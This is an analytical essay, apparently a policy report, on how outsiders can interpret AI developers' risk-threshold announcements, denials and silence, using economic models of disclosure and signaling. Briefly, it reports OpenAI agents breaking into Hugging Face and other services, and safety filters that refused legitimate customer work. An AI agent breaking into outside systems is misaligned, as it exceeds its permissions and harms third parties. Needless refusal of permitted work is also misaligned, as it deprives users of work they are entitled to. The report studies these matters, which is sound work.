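Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model goes on researchers' work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the researchers twice as fast, the whole process would take three quarters as long, so progress would be only a third faster. To double progress, AI would have to cut the researchers' time to zero or speed up the experiments too. A company can therefore honestly report both that its staff get much more done with AI and that its model is below this threshold.

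Anthropic's later denials rely on comparing its models with its staff. It judged Claude Mythos 5 "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and found that the model's abilities were on the expected trend, and it said METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic then reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for its research staff. In September it reached much the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and continued to rate the risk as low.

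These comparisons are only indirect evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. A model could be worse than every researcher at the job as a whole and still speed up a laboratory a great deal, because the company can run thousands of copies on the parts the model does well. But the work left to people would limit the pace, which makes it hard to double progress while models are far from replacing anyone. Anthropic's inference is therefore reasonable, though weaker than a direct measurement of the pace of progress.

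Anthropic had thus not announced that any model up to and including Mythos 5.1 had crossed its AI research threshold. It released the next version on November 9, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) titled a section of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risks from automated research.

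The dispute is no longer only between Anthropic and its critics. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that this was Anthropic's first release since a third-party report, METR's November 5 assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. An outsider estimating that acceleration should give such an assessment more weight than another sentence in a system card, because METR set out to measure the acceleration itself.

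### OpenAI's denial in September and crossing in November

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was below the High tier in AI self-improvement, the level of a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. On November 17, it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that tier.

OpenAI described five tests in September and, unlike Anthropic in February, no survey of staff. The most realistic used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to solving 32 of them, and still fell below the line OpenAI had set for High. The other tests involved:

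- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip
- improving an existing open model within five hours
- entering machine-learning competitions.

OpenAI cautioned that the small training task did not show that Astra could design and run training at full scale.

These tests are less subjective than a survey, but they measure something different from what the threshold describes. A model's score at fixing bugs is only loosely related to its effect on several hundred people's work, which also depends on how they use the model and what else slows them down. OpenAI must still judge which score corresponds to a good engineering assistant.

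Three days after the September denial, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that its researchers were running more experiments, and that the findings matched a common impression among staff that AI agents were meaningfully speeding up research.

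The two statements are compatible, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But a forecaster would have concluded "below High" from the system card alone and "research is speeding up" from the later post alone. The post was more informative because it described what the system could do and how work at the company had changed. A denial is consistent with anything from a model that is useless for research to one just short of a good engineer.

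OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has one section on the evaluations used to assess High and another on assessments included for information, so the November decision appears to have also rested on tests of tasks. The next day, November 18, the company published more direct evidence about its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026), the second post in the series, covers how much researchers use agents, what that use costs compared with human labor, how many experiments the researchers run and how they think AI affects their work.

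GPT-6.2 Astra crossed the threshold 75 days after its predecessor fell short. The improvement may have been small if its predecessor was already close to the threshold. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had deployed externally at this level, so a model inside the company may have reached it earlier.

Mowshowitz again thought the crossing was to be expected given the model's abilities, and he gave OpenAI credit for admitting it rather than dodging. A reader who shared that expectation learns more from the announcement about OpenAI's willingness to report a crossing than about the model. OpenAI's later denials then deserve more weight, because a denial is stronger evidence when the developer readily admits crossings.

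### What a High rating does to a timeline

An outsider can fully accept the November designation and still have little reason to change a forecast about a different question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will carry out nearly all AI research within two years. If that is going to happen, a leading company would almost certainly have a good engineering assistant by now (probability 0.95, say). But such an assistant is also quite likely (0.70, say) if full automation is ten years away. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the forecast from 30% to 37%. These figures are again illustrative.

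A Critical rating in the same category would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI defines it as fully automated AI research, which could be shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If full automation were ten years away, hardly any company would meet that definition soon.

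The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's denials. Neither a forecaster who expects full automation in 2030 nor one who expects it in 2045 would expect AI to be doubling the pace of progress in 2026, so another statement that a model remains below the threshold does little to show which of them is right. It would be stronger evidence against someone who had predicted that a model would cross the threshold by the summer.

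### Reading silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) worked out when silence should count as bad news. Both considered a seller who knows the quality of a product, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie, and buyers who know all this. They showed that nearly all sellers of mediocre goods will still disclose their quality.

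In an AI version of the argument, five developers have models whose chances of having a dangerous ability are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each developer knows its own figure, can prove it, and wants its model to look safe. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume each model's chance is the average, 30%.

1. The developers at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. Outsiders now know that a silent developer is at 30%, 40% or 50%, and assume 40%. The developer at 30% therefore publishes.
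3. The average of the remaining two is 45%, so the developer at 40% publishes as well.
4. Only the developer at 50% is left, and its silence reveals its figure as clearly as publication would have.

In the worked example, by contrast, the absence of a designation from Ash was good news because Ash keeps its promise to announce every model it cannot clear. Outsiders can therefore infer from its silence that it cleared the model. Grossman and Milgrom's seller has made no such promise and speaks only when speaking helps. An outsider has to know which of the two a developer resembles before inferring anything from its silence.

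The argument works best for a developer that normally reports and suddenly stops. OpenAI's recent cards give a status in each of its three categories. If its next card left out AI self-improvement, readers would know that OpenAI had the tests, had run them before and could easily publish the result. Suppose the chance of an omission was 10% if the model had crossed the next threshold and 1% if it had not. An outsider who had put the probability of a crossing at 10% should then raise it to 53%, a larger shift than Ash's precautionary designation produced.

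The premises fail for many developers. The first premise is that the seller knows the quality of its product. A developer that has not tested its model has no results to hide, so its silence shows at most that it did not test. A developer that does test may still not get a clear answer, as happened to Anthropic with Opus 4 in biology. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the chain of disclosures breaks when buyers can't tell whether a silent seller knows anything, because sellers with bad news can then pass for ignorant ones.

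Cedar is an example of this. Its figures would arise if it tested one model in ten, announced every real ability it found, and raised a false alarm about a fifth of the tested models that lacked the ability. Nearly all of its silence would then come from models it never tested, and silence about those is equally likely whether or not they have the ability. An outsider who knew that Cedar had tested a particular model and then said nothing would be right to lower their estimate that the model has the ability, but outsiders seldom know this.

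A developer that publishes no safety framework has not said what it would report or at what risk level, so an outsider cannot treat its silence as a missing report. A company with a framework can leave the same gap in a single domain, as Anthropic did in cybersecurity with Claude Mythos Preview.

Proof can also be expensive to produce, and publishing it can do harm. A laboratory trial like Active Site's costs nearly two million dollars and may give an ambiguous result. Anthropic withholds the results of its nuclear tests, and OpenAI won't name the products that Astra broke into while they may still be unpatched. So a responsible company and one with something to hide could both stay silent on such points. The argument also assumes that developers want their models to look harmless, but some may prefer them to look powerful.

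When a developer is silent, an outsider usually has to set the silence aside and look at the model, starting with public tests. ExploitBench has a public leaderboard, and a model that scores like GPT-5.6 Sol there probably has roughly similar hacking abilities, whether or not its developer has defined a risk tier for them. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it compared Opus 5's research abilities with those of Mythos 5. The inference is rough, since a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it is better than keeping the prior estimate for every company that doesn't publish.

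Outsiders cannot run such a comparison on a model that a developer keeps to itself. OpenAI's commitment to publish results covers major deployments, so it could use a model internally for some time without reporting its tier. It chose to discuss Astra before release, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes notes on how it covers unreleased models. This gap matters more in AI research than elsewhere because a model can speed up a company's research without ever being sold.

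## Who gains from announcing and who gains from not announcing

Outsiders should read a developer's silence differently depending on whether the company would rather its model look harmless or powerful. AI companies have reasons to want both. A frightening announcement can bring attention and customers, while a high risk tier can delay a product or make it refuse requests from paying users.

Skeptics concentrate on the wish to look powerful. Their argument has four steps:

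1. A claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is capable.
2. The developer profits when people believe that its model is capable.
3. Nobody outside the company can check the claim.
4. Outsiders should therefore discount it.

### Danger as an advertisement

The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, is good evidence that a warning can advertise a model. Thomas Friedman of The New York Times called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was "arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area". Newport writes in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Friedman thought any criminal or small country could hack any major infrastructure system if Mythos became widely available. The model's results in the British government's first tests fell far short of that.

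Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement "was a PR success, if nothing else". He said a large fraction of his colleagues regarded the model as more of the same.

A warning only works as an advertisement if customers want the skill that makes the model dangerous, as they do in cybersecurity. Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements rather than special training, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and a model that can find a subtle flaw in somebody else's code can also help a software company fix its own. A model that speeds up AI research is at least as attractive, particularly to investors. But hardly any customers want help making biological viruses, so a biology designation is a much weaker advertisement.

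### Who profits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. He compared its approach to telling people, "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head", and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reports that he conceded some of the safety concerns were real.

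Altman runs a direct competitor, and his comparison reverses who paid whom. Platformer reported that Anthropic gave the organizations in its Mythos program, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. Free credits can still be good business, because a company that builds its security work around Mythos may go on to pay for it.

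OpenAI also combined a warning with a sales pitch when it launched GPT-6 Astra, two days after declaring the model Critical. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence). Huxiu's *OpenAI正式发布GPT-6 Astra模型，限量开放* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged software developers 2.5 times as much for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher price doesn't show that the Critical label helped sell the model, because Astra was also better at ordinary work.

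Both companies plan to sell shares to the public, so they have more to gain from looking capable. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17 as part of that process. Investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Convincing investors that the company is worth 1% more would add at least $15 billion to that valuation.

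It is less clear that warnings convince investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI doom, while another investor said the company's warnings were credible. The investors who wanted him to talk less probably didn't think the warnings reliably raised the value of their shares. But they were objecting to his general predictions, and they may respond differently to a claim about what one product can do.

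The remaining motive is influence over regulation. Altman argued that fear is an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had made a similar accusation against Amodei in 2025, which Amodei vehemently denied, according to Fortune (2025). Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly all AI developers. The charge is plausible because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one, but there is little evidence that designations have brought Anthropic this kind of influence. Anthropic itself complained that its uncertain findings on biology gave it only a weak case for industry-wide action.

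Others besides developers profit from alarm. Swire pointed out that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have a rational incentive to stress the worst consequences of a new development. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity official, observed that organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". So unless a security vendor has tested the model, its agreement with a developer's warning is weaker confirmation than it appears.

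### GPT-2 in 2019

The skeptics' best precedent is GPT-2, the last model before Mythos that a major developer had called too dangerous to release to the public. OpenAI announced the model, which could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote it.

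François Chollet, who founded the Keras software library, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. VentureBeat noted that other researchers could not fully verify the results. According to Zeus News, machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. EFF, the digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

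OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version 8% of the full size and reaching half the full size by August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) says the purpose was to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell found that readers believed GPT-2's news articles nearly as often as articles from The New York Times.

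Other people had meanwhile recreated GPT-2. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to prevent copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). In November, OpenAI published the full version and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. One of its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

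OpenAI had been right about what GPT-2 could do, but nine months later there was little sign of the harm it had feared. The delay may have prevented some misuse, though probably not much, since anyone determined enough could use a copy. The attention OpenAI received doesn't show that attention was its motive. It eventually made the model freely available, and its policy director, Jack Clark, said the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Whatever OpenAI's motive, the case is a reason to discount a developer's predictions of harm more heavily than its reports of what a model did in tests.

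Outsiders could check GPT-2 by rebuilding it, but Mythos and Astra are hard to rebuild, so outsiders depend on the developers for access. The British AI Security Institute had access to Mythos, and the security company Irregular tested Astra, so some outsiders can check claims about cybersecurity. Claims about AI research are much harder to check because most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

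### The pressure to find nothing

Designating a model as higher-risk can force a developer to slow or pause development, which the skeptics' argument leaves out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described this pressure from inside the company. Under the old policy, models that crossed the higher thresholds for weapons and AI research would have needed protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it so much that the effect was similar.

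He wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines "could be extremely damaging to the company" and would have little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities and that safeguards were on track. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was defending the removal of the pause commitments, and his vivid account of their bad effects helped his case. But the account embarrasses his employer, and he was in a position to feel the pressure. His report that the pressure existed is better evidence than his assurance that it did no harm, because people often can't tell whether pressure has affected a close decision.

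Pressure can bias a result without anybody lying. Suppose a test is so noisy that a borderline model has a 50% chance of being cleared. If the company repeats the test once after an alarming result but never after a reassuring one, it will clear 75% of such models, even though rechecking an alarming result seems like ordinary care. Anthropic has relied on staff surveys and comparisons with human engineers to assess models' AI research abilities, and these methods leave even more room for bias.

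Lower tiers also burden the company, though they don't stop its work. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's filters for biological and chemical weapons required many teams with different priorities to cooperate, and that staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests from customers whose legitimate work the filters blocked.

Such complaints can change a product. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos that intervened 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) linked the change to customers' concerns about refusals. Also on September 1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its threshold for known weapons. The two decisions are compatible if the new filters are more precise. They show that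 a developer can make a tier less burdensome while keeping the label, so outsiders can't assume that a tier imposes the same burden from one model to the next.

By contrast, OpenAI warned that day that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. It also conceded to Axios that the limits would prevent some defensive work (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

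Legal exposure is harder to estimate. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation and slower releases among the ways AI safety problems could hurt investors. A designation might later serve as evidence that a company knew what its model could do. It can also attract legislation. A news story about Astra on Rep. Ted Lieu's website also explains the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed US law.

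But silence also has legal risks. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warnings used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus are statements to investors for which the company is legally liable. Shareholders may sue a company that sells shares while leaving out a serious risk it knows about. Selling shares to the public therefore gives a developer some reason to admit a dangerous ability, though it still has reasons to play one down.

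### Where to expect exaggeration

Given these pressures, outsiders should generally expect developers to overstate a model's risk when the higher tier puts little burden on the developer and makes the product look good, and to understate it when reaching the tier would stop the company's work. The effect is largest when the evidence is ambiguous, because the developer then has the most room to choose the tier.

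*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker, one who knows the truth but wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat different. The paper studies cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and outsiders match their precautions to their best estimate of it. A developer that hopes to look powerful wants them to react as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. If outsiders believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one it announced. Outsiders who knew this would stop believing the figures.

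A vaguer statement can still be believable. If danger is measured from 0 to 1, a developer that wants it to look 0.1 higher than it is can call it "low" below 0.3 and "high" above. Outsiders then estimate 0.15 when they hear "low" and 0.65 when they hear "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. At any other value, the honest word brings the estimate closer to the one it wants. The dividing line is 0.7 for a developer that wants the danger to look 0.1 lower, by the same reasoning.

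| What the developer wants | Outsiders' estimate after "high" | Outsiders' estimate after "low" |
|---|---|---|
| To look 0.1 more dangerous | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| To look 0.1 less dangerous | 0.85 | 0.35 |

A warning from a reluctant developer is therefore stronger evidence than the same warning from an eager one, and a reassurance from a reluctant developer is weaker evidence. In this example, if the developer wanted to shift the estimate by 0.25 or more in either direction, outsiders would learn nothing from its statements. Real announcements are usually more informative than statements that can't be checked and carry no penalty for lying, because developers publish test results that outsiders can partly check and may be held liable in court for false statements.

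### Three cases

Applying ASL-3 was fairly easy for Anthropic, which had prepared the protections in advance and later called their cost reasonable. The label did little to advertise Claude Opus 4's usefulness, but it fit Anthropic's reputation for caution. Under the rule, we should therefore expect the announcement to have mildly overstated the risk, and nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

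This could happen without a marketing motive, however. Forecasters with no model to sell had also expected AI to help novices a good deal. A cautious company and one that wants publicity will both designate early when doing so places little burden on them. Outsiders can't use the rule to tell the two apart, but they should give the label less weight in either case, because it would probably have appeared even if the model lacked the ability.

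Astra is a harder case for the rule. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development and can halt work, so OpenAI had a reason to keep testing until it could justify not making an announcement. Instead, it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, within a day of reaching that conclusion.

One explanation is that hacking ability attracts customers, so the announcement had benefits as well as drawbacks for OpenAI. Another is that OpenAI was already tightening its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, so the designation added less to its burden than the framework alone would suggest. The rule depends on the burden the label adds, which can be small for a company that has already stopped some of its work for another reason.

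OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares but behaved differently, so those plans can't explain much here. On August 14, a week after OpenAI's warning, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate and argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Keeping researchers is a commercial motive for caution that the skeptics' argument doesn't include.

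For AI self-improvement, the rule leads to different conclusions about OpenAI's two tiers. By November OpenAI had already adopted stricter security for models at Critical in cybersecurity, so a High rating for self-improvement probably added little burden. It also suggested to investors that the company's AI was speeding up its own development. Outsiders should therefore discount that announcement somewhat. A Critical rating for self-improvement could halt further development, so outsiders should be more suspicious when OpenAI denies that a model is Critical than when it denies that a model is High.

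Anthropic's denials fit the rule less well. Its denial for Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three weeks before the company dropped its pause commitments, but it concerned a lower threshold than those Karnofsky discussed. Crossing that threshold would have required a report, which Anthropic published anyway. After February, a crossing no longer obliged the company to pause, so under the rule Anthropic should have become more willing to admit one, but it kept issuing denials. The models may have been below the new threshold, or Anthropic may still have worried about regulators and investors, and the incentives alone don't show which.

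### What OpenAI paid over Astra

A company can make its words more believable by doing something expensive. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this works, using the case of employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In a version of his example, productive workers earn 2 and others earn 1 if employers can tell them apart, and a degree costs a productive worker 0.75 but an unproductive one 1.5. The degree raises pay by 1, so only productive workers get it, and employers can rely on it even if the course taught nothing useful. A costly signal works because it costs more for people who would be faking, who might still pay a price that was merely high.

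Pausing a training run meets this condition reasonably well. Any company that pauses loses time, but if its models might break into other companies' systems, the pause also protects it from an expensive accident. A company with harmless models would lose the same time and gain only publicity. The same is true of paying for extra monitoring.

Withholding a capability is a weaker signal, although the public can see it more easily. A company whose model is bad at hacking gives up less by blocking hacking requests than a company whose model is excellent at it, which is the reverse of what Spence's argument requires. The decisions to withhold GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are therefore weaker evidence about those models than outside tests are.

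OpenAI reported the following costs around the Astra announcements.

| Cost | What the public can check | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Only OpenAI's account | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Largest planned training run on hold until August 28 | Only OpenAI's account | The incident and concern about Astra's abilities |
| Pause in internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Only OpenAI's account | Mainly the August 7 statement |
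| Monitoring at about 20% of the computing power monitored | Only OpenAI's estimate | New rules for all models at least as capable as Sol, plus a further rule for Astra |
| Limits on advanced cybersecurity work | Refusals that customers meet | The designation |
| Release delayed to September 3 | The date, but not the original schedule | Work on safeguards against misuse and unauthorized actions |

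The two-week pause is weak evidence about Astra, although it received the most attention. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident, including some for Astra, to harden its systems. It had earlier told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Both statements can be true if the incident led OpenAI to speed up changes it already wanted. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so the pause mostly reflects what OpenAI had learned from its other models.

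The largest training run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back may have delayed a later product but did not require OpenAI to postpone the version it released. The August 7 decision most clearly affected the internal work that OpenAI stopped because it did not meet the stricter rules. On August 18 OpenAI reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, but it did not say how many or what they were worth.

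The monitoring overhead is 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity, not 20% of all OpenAI's computing. If that activity made up a quarter of the total, for example, the overhead would equal 5% of the total. OpenAI also cautioned that the share varied widely between tasks. At release, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it said took significant computing power, so the overhead would continue after the pause ended.

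Outsiders can't add all this up. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. Experts estimated that investigating the break-in had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, according to Forlini, but OpenAI would have paid for that whatever Astra's tier. The delay has slightly better support, because a White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, but the public doesn't know how long the delay was. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and would have needed some of that time anyway to test the model and prepare the launch.

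Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the pause a good sign because companies need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Freedman was more guarded, saying that what followed would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended. The costs are fair evidence that OpenAI's leaders were worried about what their models might do during training, but they add little to the case that Astra in particular deserved a Critical rating. Irregular's tests and the working exploits are much better evidence for that rating.

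## Who defines the threshold, who can change it and who can check the result

Irregular could test Astra because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical that Astra had to meet. Outsiders can learn from a crossing only if the threshold hasn't changed since they last looked and someone outside the developer can check the model against it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each rewritten their frameworks at least once since the start of 2025. Some revisions changed the ability that a label describes, while others changed only what the company has to do once a model gets the label.

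### The insiders that ASL-3 security need not stop

The only insiders that ASL-3's protections against theft of the weights previously did not have to cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened this exclusion to all insiders who are sophisticated or compromised by a state.

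"Sophisticated" refers here to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 security therefore does not have to stop an engineer who works with those systems every day and decides to sell the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger behind its weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. That is a fair reason to expect theft to be rare, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

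The revision did not change the weapons threshold, so Anthropic's announcement meant the same thing about Opus 4's abilities as it would have two weeks earlier. But ASL-3 now stood for less protection, and Anthropic could apply it more easily. A security official who used the label to estimate how secure the model's weights were should have lowered that estimate.

### The promise to define ASL-4

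On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of abandoning a different commitment. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quoted the company's 2023 policy, in which it promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic was applying ASL-3, but its policy still left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Since then, "ASL" has meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise was more specific. It also committed Anthropic to having "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was close to the next level, before it trained an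 ASL-3 model.

Lovely was right that Anthropic had made the promise and no longer kept it, but Anthropic had dropped it more than seven weeks before the release, in version 2.1 of its policy, dated March 31, 2025. The changelog in the full policy records that the company had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. The summary on Anthropic's web page mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the change.

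Precautionary designations can leave it unclear whether duties that begin at a threshold have begun. A reader of Lovely's post, for example, asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold. This defense is weak, because the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having reached the threshold if it could not rule that out.

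The dispute has little bearing on what Anthropic claimed about the model. When Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, it had a written threshold for the relevant weapons ability: helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons program. Outsiders could not know which protections Anthropic would add if a later model reached that threshold. In a comment under his post, Lovely agreed that the change on insiders was the more significant retreat.

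### Anthropic's third version

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not implement the required safeguards. It could use temporary measures of equal strength. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from sale or delete the weights, depending on which safeguards were missing, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was ready.

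Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that one company might be unable to meet the old requirements for the higher levels, citing as an example a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic publishes its own plans as nonbinding goals and publicly grades its progress. In April it clarified that it can still choose to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

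The labels also changed. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, which made three further versions of its policy in about three months. A statement from January 2026 that a model is below the AI research threshold can't be compared directly with one from June, because the two refer to different abilities and crossing the threshold would have had different consequences. Outsiders who keep a record of designations should note the policy version beside each one.

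### OpenAI's framework after Astra

OpenAI changed the consequences of a High rating in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The same revision dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category that OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Outsiders can therefore infer nothing from the absence of High or Critical ratings for these risks in later system cards.

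Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is more restrictive. If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. The model's tier would stay the same, so outsiders would have to look for the announcement to learn that the safeguards had changed.

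OpenAI also wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters on August 18, 2026, eleven days after its first statement about Astra, that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, before publishing a new version. The words "Preparedness Framework" in its announcement still linked to its page about the April 2025 update. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

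The delay has one advantage for outsiders. In August, OpenAI repeated its 2025 definition of Critical almost exactly, so it did not move the threshold to fit Astra. The consequences of the rating are harder to check. OpenAI described the protections it had added for Astra, but its published framework doesn't include the Critical standard those protections had to meet before development could continue. OpenAI therefore decided both what the standard required and whether the protections met it.

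The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganization would not change how OpenAI defines its risk thresholds, but it could change how thoroughly OpenAI tests models against them.

### Google's lower tier and stricter security

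Google published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026, without the press release that had accompanied earlier versions. A researcher at GovAI, a center that studies AI governance, identified two main changes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google added the Tracked Capability Levels and raised the security it recommends for models that reach a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse. The new standard adds measures against insiders, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access. Anthropic had relaxed its own standard on insider threats a year earlier.

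Neither change alters the CCLs themselves, so "reached the CCL" still describes the same ability as it did under the September 2025 version, though it now comes with more protection. "Did not reach the CCL" is now a less complete answer, because the model may have reached the tracked level below it. For weapons, the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the GovAI researcher points out that Google doesn't explain how to distinguish the two.

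### Three definitions of one danger

Biological and chemical weapons are the best domain for comparing the three companies, because each has a threshold there. The table uses Anthropic's definition from May 2025, which applied when the company activated ASL-3.

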